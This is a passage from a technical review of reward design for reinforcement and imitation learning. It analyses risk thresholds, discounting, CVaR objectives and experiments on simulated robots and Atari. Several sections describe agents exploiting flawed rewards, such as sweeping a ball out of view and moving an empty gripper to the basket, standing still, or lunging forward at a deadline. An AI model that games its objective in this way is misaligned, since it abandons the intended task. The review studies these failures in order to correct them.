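If failure counts as position 0, an agent at position 8 loses 8 when it fails. The threshold becomes (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 0.9, the same as at the start. The reward for the whole episode is 9 for walking and 10p for jumping, no matter when the agent jumps.

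| Reward | Position 0, 9 steps left | Position 4, 5 steps left | Position 8, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Difference, failure keeps the position earned | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Difference, failure counts as position 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Task reward alone | any p above 0 | any p above 0 | any p above 0 |

The best-so-far reward gives the thresholds in the second row because it never takes back reward the agent has already earned. Under the task reward alone, an agent that can't finish by walking loses no reward by taking risks. This is fine if failure only means a missed deadline, but a broken part also scores 0, so the agent has no incentive to avoid breaking one.

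Small implementation details can change these results. If the program rewards the agent for position 8 on the step when the jump fails, the late threshold under the full reward drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and the agent is no longer cautious near the end.

Shifting the scale so that positions run from −10 to 0 introduces the termination bias described earlier, so the agent prefers jumping to walking even when the jump is certain to fail. This bias can also look like success in some simple environments, where *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* found that agents with negative rewards learned to complete the task without any information from expert trajectories.

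The limit of one chance to jump also matters. If the agent could jump at any step and kept its position after a failure, then under the difference reward it would walk to position 8 before jumping. Its expected final position would be 8 + 2p, which is always better than the 10p from jumping at once. Under the full reward, each step of delay loses part of the gain, so the agent should jump immediately or not at all.

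The thresholds assume that the agent knows p, but a learning agent has to estimate it. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, below the 0.775 threshold for the 20-step episode. An agent that tries the jump ten times has a 38% chance of seeing at least eight successes, which would make the shortcut look worthwhile. Even when a shortcut is worthwhile, an agent may stop trying it if the first few attempts fail.

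### Setting the failure position

In the difference-reward example, a failure position of f gives a threshold of (9 − f)/(10 − f). To make the agent require a 99% chance of success, the designer would have to set f to −90. Setting f to 0 cancels the reward the agent has already received but adds no penalty for the damage.

A reward function for driving can seem plausible and still favor an unacceptable level of risk. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate on this test, seven gave the crash a higher return. A plain difference reward would do the same, since the crashed car reached position 0.5 and the parked car stayed at 0.

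Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more reward than driving. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and they say it shouldn't have to meet real-world standards.

If completing a trip is worth 1 and staying parked is worth 0, a designer who wants at least 9,999 successes in 10,000 trips has to score a crash at −9,999. An agent trained with such a large penalty may learn to stay parked, because its early driving is too dangerous. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. Both seem better than making training easier by permanently keeping the penalty too small.

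Progress estimators may also give a high score to a dropped object that is close to its target. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned potential isn't guaranteed to be 0 in final states, so the designer has to set it to 0 there.

### Deadlines and falling over the line

A deadline can have the same effect with other kinds of reward. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that maximises its return over a fixed period may take more risks as the end approaches. In their example, a car in a queue earns reward only by reaching an exit nine places ahead. At each step, it moves forward with probability 0.5 if it stays in the queue and 0.8 if it overtakes, but overtaking also has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode.

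With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue always succeeds, while overtaking at every step succeeds 35% of the time. With exactly nine steps left, the car must advance on every step to succeed, which has a 0.2% chance if it stays in the queue and 13% if it overtakes. The better policy therefore depends on both the car's position and the time left.

Pardo and colleagues gave one agent the remaining time as an input, and it learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without this input settled on various suboptimal strategies, depending on the random seed. The same problem arises with position rewards. At position 8, a policy without the remaining time as an input has to act the same way with one step left as with ten.

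Pardo and colleagues also describe how Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward near the end of its time, gaining extra distance in what they call a "photo finish". In a longer episode, the fall would have cut off future reward, but here the robot kept the distance it had gained and had no future reward to lose. A position reward under a strict time limit creates the same incentive if the agent keeps credit for its final position when it fails.

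For tasks that continue beyond the training episode, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends treating the time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task, so that the agent still has future reward to lose. A Hopper trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. The method doesn't suit tasks with a real deadline, because it credits the agent with reward it will never have time to earn.

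### What discounting does to caution

Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry even under the difference reward. Take the ten-step walk from the start again, with enough time to finish and γ = 0.9. The walk earns 1 per step, which is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.513.

The jump is worth 10p, so the threshold is 0.651. Without discounting it was 1.

With a task reward of 1 on completion, the walk is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and the jump is worth p, so the threshold is only 0.387. The agent accepts up to a 61% chance of failure to finish nine steps sooner. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on the expected return as a 10% chance, after each step, that the episode ends without further reward, so the agent values the walk as if it could fail, even though it always works.

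At γ = 0.99, the thresholds rise to 0.956 for the plain difference and 0.914 for the task reward. In this example, raising the discount factor increases the agent's caution much more than switching rewards does.

Exact potential-based shaping leaves the task reward's threshold unchanged, at 0.387 or 0.914. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that it shifts the returns of successful and failed runs from the same start by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Exact shaping can help an agent learn the task sooner, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking risks that the task reward and discount factor favour.

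The result changes if the designer keeps the potential of final states. For example, with position scaled from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent at 0.5 can either finish in five safe steps or jump. Under the task reward, or with exact shaping, jumping is better if its probability of success is above 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If failure keeps a potential of 0.5 and completion keeps 1, this threshold falls to 0.549, because the agent still earns something when it fails.

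A designer may accept this distortion to get a useful signal from failed attempts. *Tev* (2026), which trains language-model agents on long tasks, deliberately gives progress credit that doesn't preserve the ranking of policies. In its warehouse environment, the agent has to produce a chain of tables. On one set of 192 attempts, the reward for completion alone was always 0, so the training algorithm had no differences between attempts to learn from.

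*Tev* also limits how much harm the progress credit can do. Suppose success is worth 1 and full progress adds λ. A policy that succeeds with probability p₁ and otherwise fails just short of completion scores about p₁ + λ. A policy that succeeds with probability p₂ and otherwise fails near the start scores about (1 + λ)p₂. The less successful policy can score higher only if p₂ − p₁ is below λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.25, this limit is at most 0.2. The guarantee is useful, but 20 percentage points is a large loss on a task where failure does damage.

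### The last step

The final move of a task is often the riskiest. Suppose an agent can wait safely at position 0.9 forever, or try to finish. Success takes it to position 1, and failure leaves it at 0.5 for good. If the episode never ends and completion keeps paying 1 per step, the agent under the full reward should try only when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 > 0.9,

which means p must be above 0.8. The discount factor cancels because it scales all three streams of reward equally. The plain difference gives the same threshold. Under the task reward alone, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent should try at any p above 0.

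Tan and colleagues describe a semantic trap in which the agent prefers a safe, incomplete state to a risky route to completion. The trap depends on this risk, because the agent would finish if the last step were safe and it kept receiving reward after completion.

The threshold also depends on whether failure is permanent. If the agent could climb back from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps, it would lose only about 0.99 in reward from a failed attempt at γ = 0.99, and would still gain 10 from success. The threshold would then fall from 0.8 to about 0.09. A robot that can pick up a dropped plug therefore has much less reason to stall than one whose failed attempts bend the pins.

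The threshold of 0.8 also depends on how the expert divided their time during the demonstration. If the final insertion took 30% of the recording, time labels would put the waiting state at 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the threshold would fall to (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Demonstrating the last step more slowly and carefully could therefore make the agent accept more risk there, even though the danger is the same.

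*SCoCaT* (2026) shows how a spacecraft can prefer hovering just outside its goal to docking, even when it would keep receiving reward at the goal. The cause is a safety method that gives the agent a chance of losing all future reward when it breaks a constraint. Without that method, the agent would prefer hovering only if it gave more reward per step than the goal.

At γ = 0.99, a 30% termination probability per step in the goal state reduces the goal's value to 2.3% of what it would otherwise be. The paper's reward weights give hovering 99% as much reward as docking, so a termination rule meant to make docking safe can make hovering the better choice even at a probability of about 0.01% per step.

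### Objectives that penalise bad outcomes

So far the objective has been the agent's average return. *Risk-averse reinforcement learning* changes the objective to give more weight to bad outcomes. A common choice is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. With α = 0.1, the agent is trained to increase its average return over the worst tenth of its runs.

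When the alternative is a safe route with a fixed return, CVaR multiplies the failure rate the agent will accept on the shortcut by α. Under the full reward with 20 steps, the ordinary agent accepts a failure rate of up to 22.5%. At α = 0.1, failures count ten times as heavily within the worst tenth of runs, so the agent accepts at most 2.25%. The success threshold rises from 0.775 to 0.9775. For the task reward at γ = 0.9, it rises from 0.387 to 0.939.

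Exact shaping doesn't interfere with this remedy if every episode starts in the same state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping then shifts every run's return by the same constant, so the worst tenth contains the same runs. If episodes start at different positions, the shift varies between them, and a designer who pools all the runs before picking the worst tenth may select different runs and favour a different policy.

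Copying a careful expert doesn't reliably limit risk. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte et al., 2019) shows that an agent can closely match an expert's average behaviour and still have much worse bad runs. If the two differ by δ in the states and actions they visit, the gap in CVaR can be at least δ/α, which is 20δ at α = 0.05. The paper proposes matching the expert's CVaR as well as its average cost. Estimating the expert's CVaR takes several demonstrations, but many position rewards use only a single successful recording, which contains no failures.

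Their experiments also show why standard benchmarks can hide the problem. Earlier researchers had reported that ordinary adversarial imitation handled rare bad outcomes poorly, but Lacotte and colleagues didn't find this when they used the same code. The simulated robots were deterministic, so the only randomness came from the policy, and Lacotte and colleagues had to add noise to the rewards to test their method properly.

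CVaR is harder to optimise than the average. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a problem called "blindness to success". If half of all jumps fail, the worst tenth of runs are all failures with a return of 0. Improving the success rate from 50% to 80% leaves that tenth unchanged, so the agent gets no signal that it is improving. The paper's method starts with a softer objective that includes successful runs, and samples dangerous conditions more often. In three test domains, the method learned faster than the standard one and achieved better returns on average and in the worst runs.

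Researchers are still trying to make CVaR optimization more sample-efficient. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second learning signal, based on a quantile of the returns, so that good runs also contribute to training. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable part, because an agent may need to avoid risk in only some states. That design suits tasks such as plug insertion, where the danger is concentrated in the last few steps.

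A designer can also keep the ordinary objective and add a penalty for danger to the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) does this for simulated driving, where the agent also earns reward for progress along its route. In dense traffic, two simpler versions of the reward had collision rates of 61.9% and 62.7%. The full risk-aware reward lowered the rate to 38.8%, which is still far from safe.

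## Controlled experiments: reaching late positions without doing the earlier work

The calculations so far took the agent's position as given. In practice, a program works it out from a state or an image. An agent can reach a state that resembles the end of the demonstration without doing what the expert did to get there. For example, a robot arm hovering over a basket with an empty gripper looks much like one that is about to drop a ball in.

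The reward formulas don't penalize skipping the earlier work. Under the undiscounted difference and best-so-far rewards, for example, a run that jumps from position 0 to 10 earns as much as one that passes through every position in between.

Several things make such a shortcut possible. The state description may leave out whatever the agent skipped, such as the ball. The matching rule may accept the demonstration's frames in any order. If most of the demonstration comes after a difficult step, the rewards for the later part can outweigh the reward for learning that step.

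Many of the experiments below reward closeness to demonstration frames instead of position, so they test position rewards only indirectly. But an image that closely matches a late frame would usually get a late position too.

### The basketball experiment

In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the basketball task, the arm has to grasp a ball and put it in a basket. The agent had ten videos of a scripted controller doing the task, but no record of the controller's actions and no signal of its own success.

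The reward came from *optimal transport*, a way of pairing two sets of items at the lowest total cost. The cost c of pairing an agent frame with a demonstration frame is the distance between the features that a standard image network extracts from them. If both runs have T frames, every frame has a weight of 1/T to spread over the frames of the other run. The cheapest way to spread the weights is the optimal plan μ\*, and the reward for the agent's frame i is

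r_i = −Σ_j c(o_i, o_j^e) μ\*(i, j),

where o_i is the agent's frame and o_j^e is frame j of the demonstration. The reward gets closer to 0 as the match improves.

When the researchers used only the opening part of the demonstration, the agent quickly learned to reach for the ball and grasp it. When they used the whole demonstration, it didn't learn to grasp. Instead, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved the empty gripper to the basket.

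The agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but it then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket, so its later frames matched the demonstration badly. Sweeping the ball away gave a worse match at the start than lifting it, but a much better one afterwards.

In a made-up example, an episode has 100 steps and the grasp takes the first 30. Lifting and dropping the ball incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step during the grasp and 0.5 per step after it, while sweeping incurs 0.3 and then 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for lifting is about 5.2 lower than for sweeping during the grasp but about 11.2 higher afterwards, so sweeping has the lower total. At γ = 0.9, it is 1.9 lower during the grasp and only 0.1 higher afterwards, so lifting has the lower total.

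Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that hand-written rewards usually avoid this problem because they are given only when the ball is in the gripper. A recording doesn't indicate that everything after the grasp depends on it. Matching the ball's location too, as *WayEx* does with object pose, should help if the threshold is tight enough to reject an arm without the ball.

### Raising the discount factor as the agent learns

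Their remedy, *automatic discount scheduling*, changes the discount factor γ and leaves the reward unchanged. Training starts with a low γ, so rewards from late in the episode barely count, and γ rises as the agent masters more of the demonstration.

A *progress recogniser* tracks k, the number of demonstration steps the agent can follow. It matches each of the agent's frames to the nearest demonstration frame, then finds the longest increasing subsequence of those matches. If the matches are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, one such subsequence is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, with length 5. The recogniser does this for the first k + 1 steps of the agent's run, and also compares the demonstrations with each other. It raises k by 1 when the agent's best length is at least 90% of the shortest length found between any two demonstrations.

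The discount factor is then

γ = 0.2^(1/k),

which gives the first reward after step k a weight of 0.2, and later rewards less. This makes γ about 0.90 at k = 15, 0.97 at k = 50 and 0.98 at k = 100. Order therefore affects training only through the schedule, since the reward itself still ignores it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the method on nine Meta-World tasks with eight random seeds each. They compared it with the same reward at γ = 0.99, an adversarial method called GAIfO, and BCO, which infers the expert's missing actions and copies them. The schedule gave the highest final success rate on seven of the nine tasks and learned faster on eight. These results are slightly weaker than those claimed in the paper's abstract. The gains were larger on harder tasks such as basketball and lever-pull, where later steps clearly depend on earlier ones. Adding the schedule to GAIfO improved its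 results on five of the nine.

Fixed discount factors (γ) between 0.9 and 0.99 did worse than the automatic schedule. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 over a set number of frames was also generally worse. In basketball, the automatic schedule held γ steady while the agent was learning to grasp and lift the ball, whereas a timed schedule would have kept raising it.

The weight of 0.2 is a compromise. A lower value helped with basketball, where the hard step comes early, and a higher one helped with assembly, where the agent has to fit a ring onto a peg near the end.

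Cutting the demonstration short and lengthening it as the agent improved outperformed plain matching but not the discount schedule. If the cut comes too early, the agent gets no reward for the next behaviour it needs to learn, whereas a low discount factor γ only makes that reward smaller.

In one side experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues tested something closer to a position reward. It gave 1 for each frame whose match belonged to the longest increasing subsequence and 0 for every other frame, so the agent got more reward by moving through the demonstration in order. This reward did poorly, and they suggest that it is too coarse, because an agent whose frames all match in the right order gets the maximum even if the matches are loose.

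An independent test was less favourable to automatic scheduling. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, used two demonstrations instead of ten and moved the goal in every episode. These are some of their success rates, in percent, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Task reward alone | Matching, γ = 0.99 | Matching, γ = 0.9 | Automatic schedule |
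|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 |
| Lever-pull | 0.0 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 21.2 |
| Door-open | 0.0 | 46.2 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| Window-open | 85.6 | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| Door-lock | 86.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 20.8 | 27.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 was enough to take basketball from 0% to 76.6%, which is good evidence that late rewards were the obstacle. It also helped on stick-push, where the arm must pick up a stick before pushing with it. It worsened performance on door-open and window-open, which have no object to pick up first.

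On average, the automatic schedule did barely better than a fixed γ of 0.9. Its basketball results had a standard deviation of 44.5 points across seeds, larger than the mean, so some runs must have learned the task well while others learned almost nothing. The recogniser may have worked poorly because it had only one pair of demonstrations to compare. Fu and colleagues were also comparing the schedule with their own method, and they used different settings from the original study. Still, a fixed low γ is worth trying before the schedule.

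The task reward alone did far better than any of these methods on window-open and door-lock. If an agent can complete a task by chance often enough to learn from it, a demonstration reward can hinder learning.

### When the order of matches matters

Optimal transport treats the demonstration as an unordered collection of frames. Fu and colleagues give the example of an expert who stays in one state for two frames and then moves to another. An agent that moves to the second state and then returns to the first gets the same total reward as the expert, because it produces the same three frames. The undiscounted full reward has a similar flaw, since rearranging the positions in a run doesn't change their sum.

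The reward for a step also depends on the rest of the run, because the optimal plan pairs all the frames at once. Two runs with identical openings can therefore receive different rewards for those openings. This makes the agent's estimates of future reward less stable.

Fu and colleagues' modified method, TemporalOT, compares short sequences of frames instead of single frames and lets the agent's frame i match only demonstration frames close to i in time. The average success rate over the nine tasks rose to 61.1%, with 94.4% on basketball and 97.6% on stick-push.

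However, TemporalOT assumes the agent moves at about the same speed as the expert. An agent that finds a faster route will match the wrong part of the demonstration and lose reward, so the method discourages the speedups that position rewards usually allow. ORCA (Huey and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the agent for covering the demonstration's subgoals in the same order as the expert, without tying it to the expert's timing. An empty gripper over the basket would earn little, because the agent hasn't covered the grasp.

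Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, tested two simpler rewards that don't use optimal transport. The *minimum-distance reward* is minus the distance from the agent's state to the nearest demonstration state, wherever that state comes in the sequence. The *segment-matching reward* divides the demonstration into as many segments as the agent's run has steps, and compares step t only with segment t.

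In offline tests, the agent learned from a fixed dataset of recorded runs and couldn't try anything new. In online tests, it practised nine Meta-World tasks using camera images. The averages below come from the paper's totals. The offline figures are normalised scores for one learning algorithm, and the online figures are success rates in percent.

| Test | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Segment matching | Minimum distance |
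|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: walking and running (9 datasets) | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| Offline: robot hand (8 datasets) | 17.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Offline: mazes (6 datasets) | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Online: robot arm (9 tasks) | 43.5 | 50.0 | 45.9 | failed, no figure given |

Matching in order made little difference offline. The results on walking and running are weak evidence for it, though Dong and colleagues take them as support. Segment matching beat minimum distance by 29.4 points in total, but 25.2 of those points came from one dataset, where the minimum-distance scores varied enormously between seeds. With a second learning algorithm, tuned separately for each reward, the two totals were 758.9 and 758.1.

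In the mazes, the minimum-distance reward even beat the true task reward, which averaged 65.1. This may be partly because Dong and colleagues subtracted 2 from every maze reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode, this offset also gives the agent a reason to get there sooner.

The minimum-distance reward failed so badly in online learning that Dong and colleagues left it out of the results. This may be because, under the reward formula, an agent that never moves stays next to the first demonstration state and gets a reward of almost 0, the highest possible. Offline learning algorithms probably prevent this exploit because they keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which online algorithms don't do.

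Plain optimal transport also ignores order, but it solved basketball 73.9% of the time in the same tests, at γ = 0.9. It gives every demonstration frame its share of the weight, so an agent that stands still matches most of them badly. Requiring the agent to cover the whole demonstration seems to matter more than requiring it to do so in order.

Matching in order still helped online, but less than in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. TemporalOT beat plain optimal transport by 6.4 points on average, compared with about 26 points in the earlier study at γ = 0.9. About three-quarters of the 6.4-point gain came from basketball and door-lock, where plain optimal transport had standard deviations of about 36 points. The two methods were almost level on stick-push, at 98% and 97%. In these tests, matching in order mainly made success more consistent on a few tasks.

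### Checkpoints along one video

The checkpoint reward that Aytar and colleagues used for Atari games in 2018 counts only the next two checkpoints, so an agent earns nothing for reaching a late room early.

The rule makes the reward depend on which checkpoints the agent has already collected, which a single game image doesn't show. Aytar and colleagues therefore gave the agent its distances to the next two checkpoints as an extra input. In the theory of best-so-far rewards, the state must include the agent's furthest position, and this input is a practical version of that requirement.

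Different game states can still look like the same checkpoint. In Montezuma's Revenge, a room looks nearly the same whether or not the player has picked up the key. Aytar and colleagues trained their image network to judge how far apart in time two video frames were, and to match images with the game's sounds. They found units in the network that responded to the player, the enemies and the inventory. Training on sound gave more weight to keys, probably because picking one up makes a distinctive noise.

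The choice of image features had a large effect. When the researchers matched raw pixels instead, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other two games. With the trained network, the best policy for each game scored as follows, averaged over 200 episodes:

| Game | Average human | Earlier method using demonstrations | Checkpoint reward alone | Checkpoints and game points |
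|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 4,660 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 57 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 42,457 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The agent's scores when its reward left out game points show that it was doing most of the necessary work along the way. In two of the games, though, adding game points to the reward raised the score by at least 40%, so following the video alone didn't lead to the best possible play.

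Aytar and colleagues also trained agents on two other videos of Montezuma's Revenge. All three agents cleared the first level. The highest-scoring one learned from the video that looked least like its own view of the game, so differences in appearance were not the main limitation.

Later work has applied the idea to robots. RARM works similarly, but if there is no limit on how far ahead the next match can be, a robot whose empty gripper resembles a late clip could collect that clip's reward early.

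### Adding the distance to the demonstration

Checkpoints give no guidance to an agent that is far from all of them. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, use a potential with one part for getting to the demonstration and another for following it to the end:

Φ(s) = max_t [γ^(H−t) + V(s; s_t)].

Here s_t is a state on the demonstration and H − t is the number of steps from there to the last recorded move. V(s; s_t) estimates how quickly the agent can get from s to s_t and is close to 1 when they are only a few steps apart. The maximum covers only states within easy reach. With several demonstrations, the agent uses whichever gives the highest value.

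For example, suppose γ = 0.95 and V is 0.95 raised to the number of steps needed. The agent could join the demonstration in 2 steps with 20 left to follow, or in 5 steps with 10 left. The first option gives 0.90 + 0.36 = 1.26 and the second gives 0.77 + 0.60 = 1.37, so the potential is higher for joining at the later point. The discounted value of the whole trip would be the product of the two parts, not their sum, so Φ is only a rough guide. But the method uses Φ only for potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy.

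In the experiments, a simulated arm had to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. The arm had learned V beforehand by moving a puck up to 10 cm on a table without the slot. V therefore doesn't account for the walls, and a puck pressed against the outside of a wall could match a late demonstration state just inside it. With a plain position reward, the agent might well stay there. Exact shaping cancels the credit for this match over the rest of the episode, so the position can delay the agent, but staying there isn't worthwhile.

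Koprulu and colleagues gave the agent one demonstration for each starting area. With one starting area, combining shaping with replay of the demonstration during training gave an average success rate of 99% over ten agents. Replay without shaping gave 30%, and the adversarial method GAIL gave 40%. Copying the expert's actions directly gave 51%, even with 100 demonstrations.

The demonstrations were slow, at about 100 steps each, but the shaped agents finished in about 30 steps, as the shaping theorem allows. GAIL needed about 90 steps when it succeeded.

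They also tried raising the discount factor steadily from 0 to its normal value during training. At 0, the agent chooses whichever action gives the highest immediate reward, so it mostly follows the potential. The shaping reward keeps its original γ throughout, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold until the two factors are equal.

Koprulu and colleagues say the rising factor speeds up learning, but it didn't improve the final averages. With shaping and replayed demonstrations, the average was 99% with or without it. With shaping alone, the average was 69% with the rising factor and 88% without it; when there were two starting areas, these figures were 76% and 95%. The medians were all at least 94%, so the lower averages reflect a few agents that failed. Koprulu and colleagues raised the factor on a timetable, unlike Liu, Dong and colleagues, and were shaping a task reward that already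 identified success, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Using position to choose where to start

A designer can also use a demonstration without rewarding position, by starting episodes from states along it. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) started some training episodes from points that a human player had reached. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) added a schedule that moves the starting point backwards from near the end of the demonstration.

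At first the agent starts right in front of the first key and needs only one jump to get it. When at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moves slightly earlier. Training continues until the agent can play from the beginning. The only reward is the game's own score.

This avoids the empty-gripper problem, because a late starting state comes from the recording, with the key already in the inventory. The agent can't earn reward by imitating how that state looks.

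Starting late also makes exploration much easier. Salimans and Chen give the example of a row of N states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall off a cliff. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts randomly needs about 2^N steps to reach the reward, or about a million when N = 20. If it instead starts near the end and works backwards, it needs on the order of N steps to learn the right action in each of the N states, so the total grows with N², which is 400 when N = 20. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which announced the same work, calls the growth linear, but Salimans and Chen's argument and measurements support quadratic growth.

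The agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 71,500 in its only demonstration. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers hadn't known about. A reward for staying close to the demonstration would have discouraged such detours.

Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion game frames, and the result was fragile. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. OpenAI reports that some training runs for Montezuma's Revenge never converged and the team couldn't find settings that worked for the full schedule in Gravitar or Pitfall. The checkpoint reward, by contrast, had worked well in Pitfall.

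Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration brought no real benefit unless the starting point moved gradually, and that adjusting the pace to the agent's success worked better than a fixed timetable on hard games. This agrees with what Liu, Dong and colleagues later found for discount factors. Aytar and colleagues had tried restarting their agent from checkpoints along its own path and saw little improvement, perhaps because the checkpoint rewards were already guiding it.

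Backward starts also require a simulator that can load any saved state. On a real robot, someone would have to place the ball in the gripper before each attempt. Automatic discount scheduling needs no such resets because each attempt begins from the normal starting state. The rewards for carrying the ball count for little until the agent has learned to pick it up.

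## Controlled experiments: full, difference and discounted-difference rewards compared

A fair comparison of reward formulas would train several agents on the same task with the same progress scores, changing only how the reward uses those scores. Most studies instead compare a new progress estimator with older ones and keep the formula fixed. Three studies trained agents under more than one formula, on simulated robots, the computer game NetHack and real robot arms, but each comparison has at least one other difference that could explain part of the result.

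### Proximity or the change in proximity

Lee and colleagues' estimator predicts 0.95ⁿ for a state n steps from the end of a demonstration. The score is 1 at the goal, 0.95 one step earlier, 0.36 at 20 steps and 0.08 at 50. They reward the agent for the change in this score, so at each step an agent that follows the expert receives a reward equal to 5% of its new score, which is about 0.004 for a step taken 50 steps from the goal and 0.05 for the last step. On most tasks, this score worked better than one that rises by the same amount at each step.

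The complete reward is

f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′),

where f is the average prediction of five networks, U is the standard deviation of their predictions and λ sets the size of the penalty. The five networks tend to disagree about states unlike those in their training data, so the penalty discourages the agent from seeking out states with scores that may be wrong. The changes in f mostly cancel over an episode, but the penalty doesn't. An agent pays it again at every step it spends in unfamiliar states.

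Lee and colleagues compared this reward with one that pays the score f itself at every step, which is the full reward. They used four simulated tasks: walking through four connected rooms, lifting a block, pushing a block, and steering a four-legged robot to a flag. In each task, the agent had to cope with starting positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. The baseline was GAIfO-s, an adversarial method that rewards the agent for reaching states that look like the expert's. These are the average gains in success rate over that baseline:

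| Reward | Without the uncertainty penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Difference | 66.7 | 68.7 |

The gains appear to be in percentage points, since the baseline lifted the block in 1.43% of attempts and the complete method in 75.45%. If so, the difference reward beat the full reward by about 41 points without the penalty and 42 with it.

This is the clearest result in favour of rewarding differences, and it fits the theory. The progress score is never negative, so if reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent under the full reward gains by delaying. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the estimator keeps learning from the agent's own runs. Two agents that behave differently therefore also end up with different progress scores.

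The penalty contributed much less than the formula. It added 2.0 points to the difference reward and 0.6 to the full reward, although it added 18.4 to the baseline. These averages suggest the opposite of the synergy that Lee and colleagues describe between the penalty and the proximity score. The penalty did matter in block lifting, where a λ of 0.001 worked better than any other value they tried, including 0.

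The full reward did better on two tasks, the four-legged robot and Hand Rotate, in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a block to a target angle. Lee and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the full reward's bias towards longer episodes, which gives the agent more time to reach the goal. This explanation is plausible for the walking robot but less so for Hand Rotate, where only success can end an episode early, so a bonus for longer episodes should make the agent delay success.

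Another result from Hand Rotate points to time pressure instead. GAIfO-s did well on this task because its large negative rewards gave the agent an incentive to end the episode. The difference reward did poorly, even after the researchers subtracted 0.005 at every step. When they replaced it with log f − log(1 − f), which is negative whenever f is below 0.5, the agent outperformed GAIfO-s. At f = 0.1 this reward is about −2.2 per step, over 400 times the size of the 0.005 penalty. Its bias toward ending the episode is harmless in Hand Rotate because the agent can't escape the penalty by failing.

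### Progress over eight moves of NetHack

In NetHack, a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects equipment. A full game can take more than 30,000 moves, and the in-game score is a poor measure of progress towards winning. In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) trained a progress estimator on 16,478 recorded sessions by ten of the best players on a public server. The recordings show the screen but not the players' actions.

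The estimator takes two screens from the same session, i and j, and predicts how many moves separate them. Its label is

sgn(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|),

which is negative if the second screen came first. The logarithm stops distant pairs from dominating the training: eight moves become 2.2 and 8,000 moves become 9.0. At each move, the program converts the prediction back into moves, multiplies it by 0.01 and adds it to the task reward. The two screens it compares are the current one and the one from eight moves earlier.

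The progress reward is a kind of difference reward. If the estimator gave each screen a single position φ, the reward would be proportional to φ_t − φ_{t−8}. Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the sum of the last eight positions minus the sum of the first eight, so the agent would be rewarded about eight times for each unit of lasting progress and would gain nothing from a round trip. But the estimator scores pairs of screens, so a gain and its reversal need not cancel exactly.

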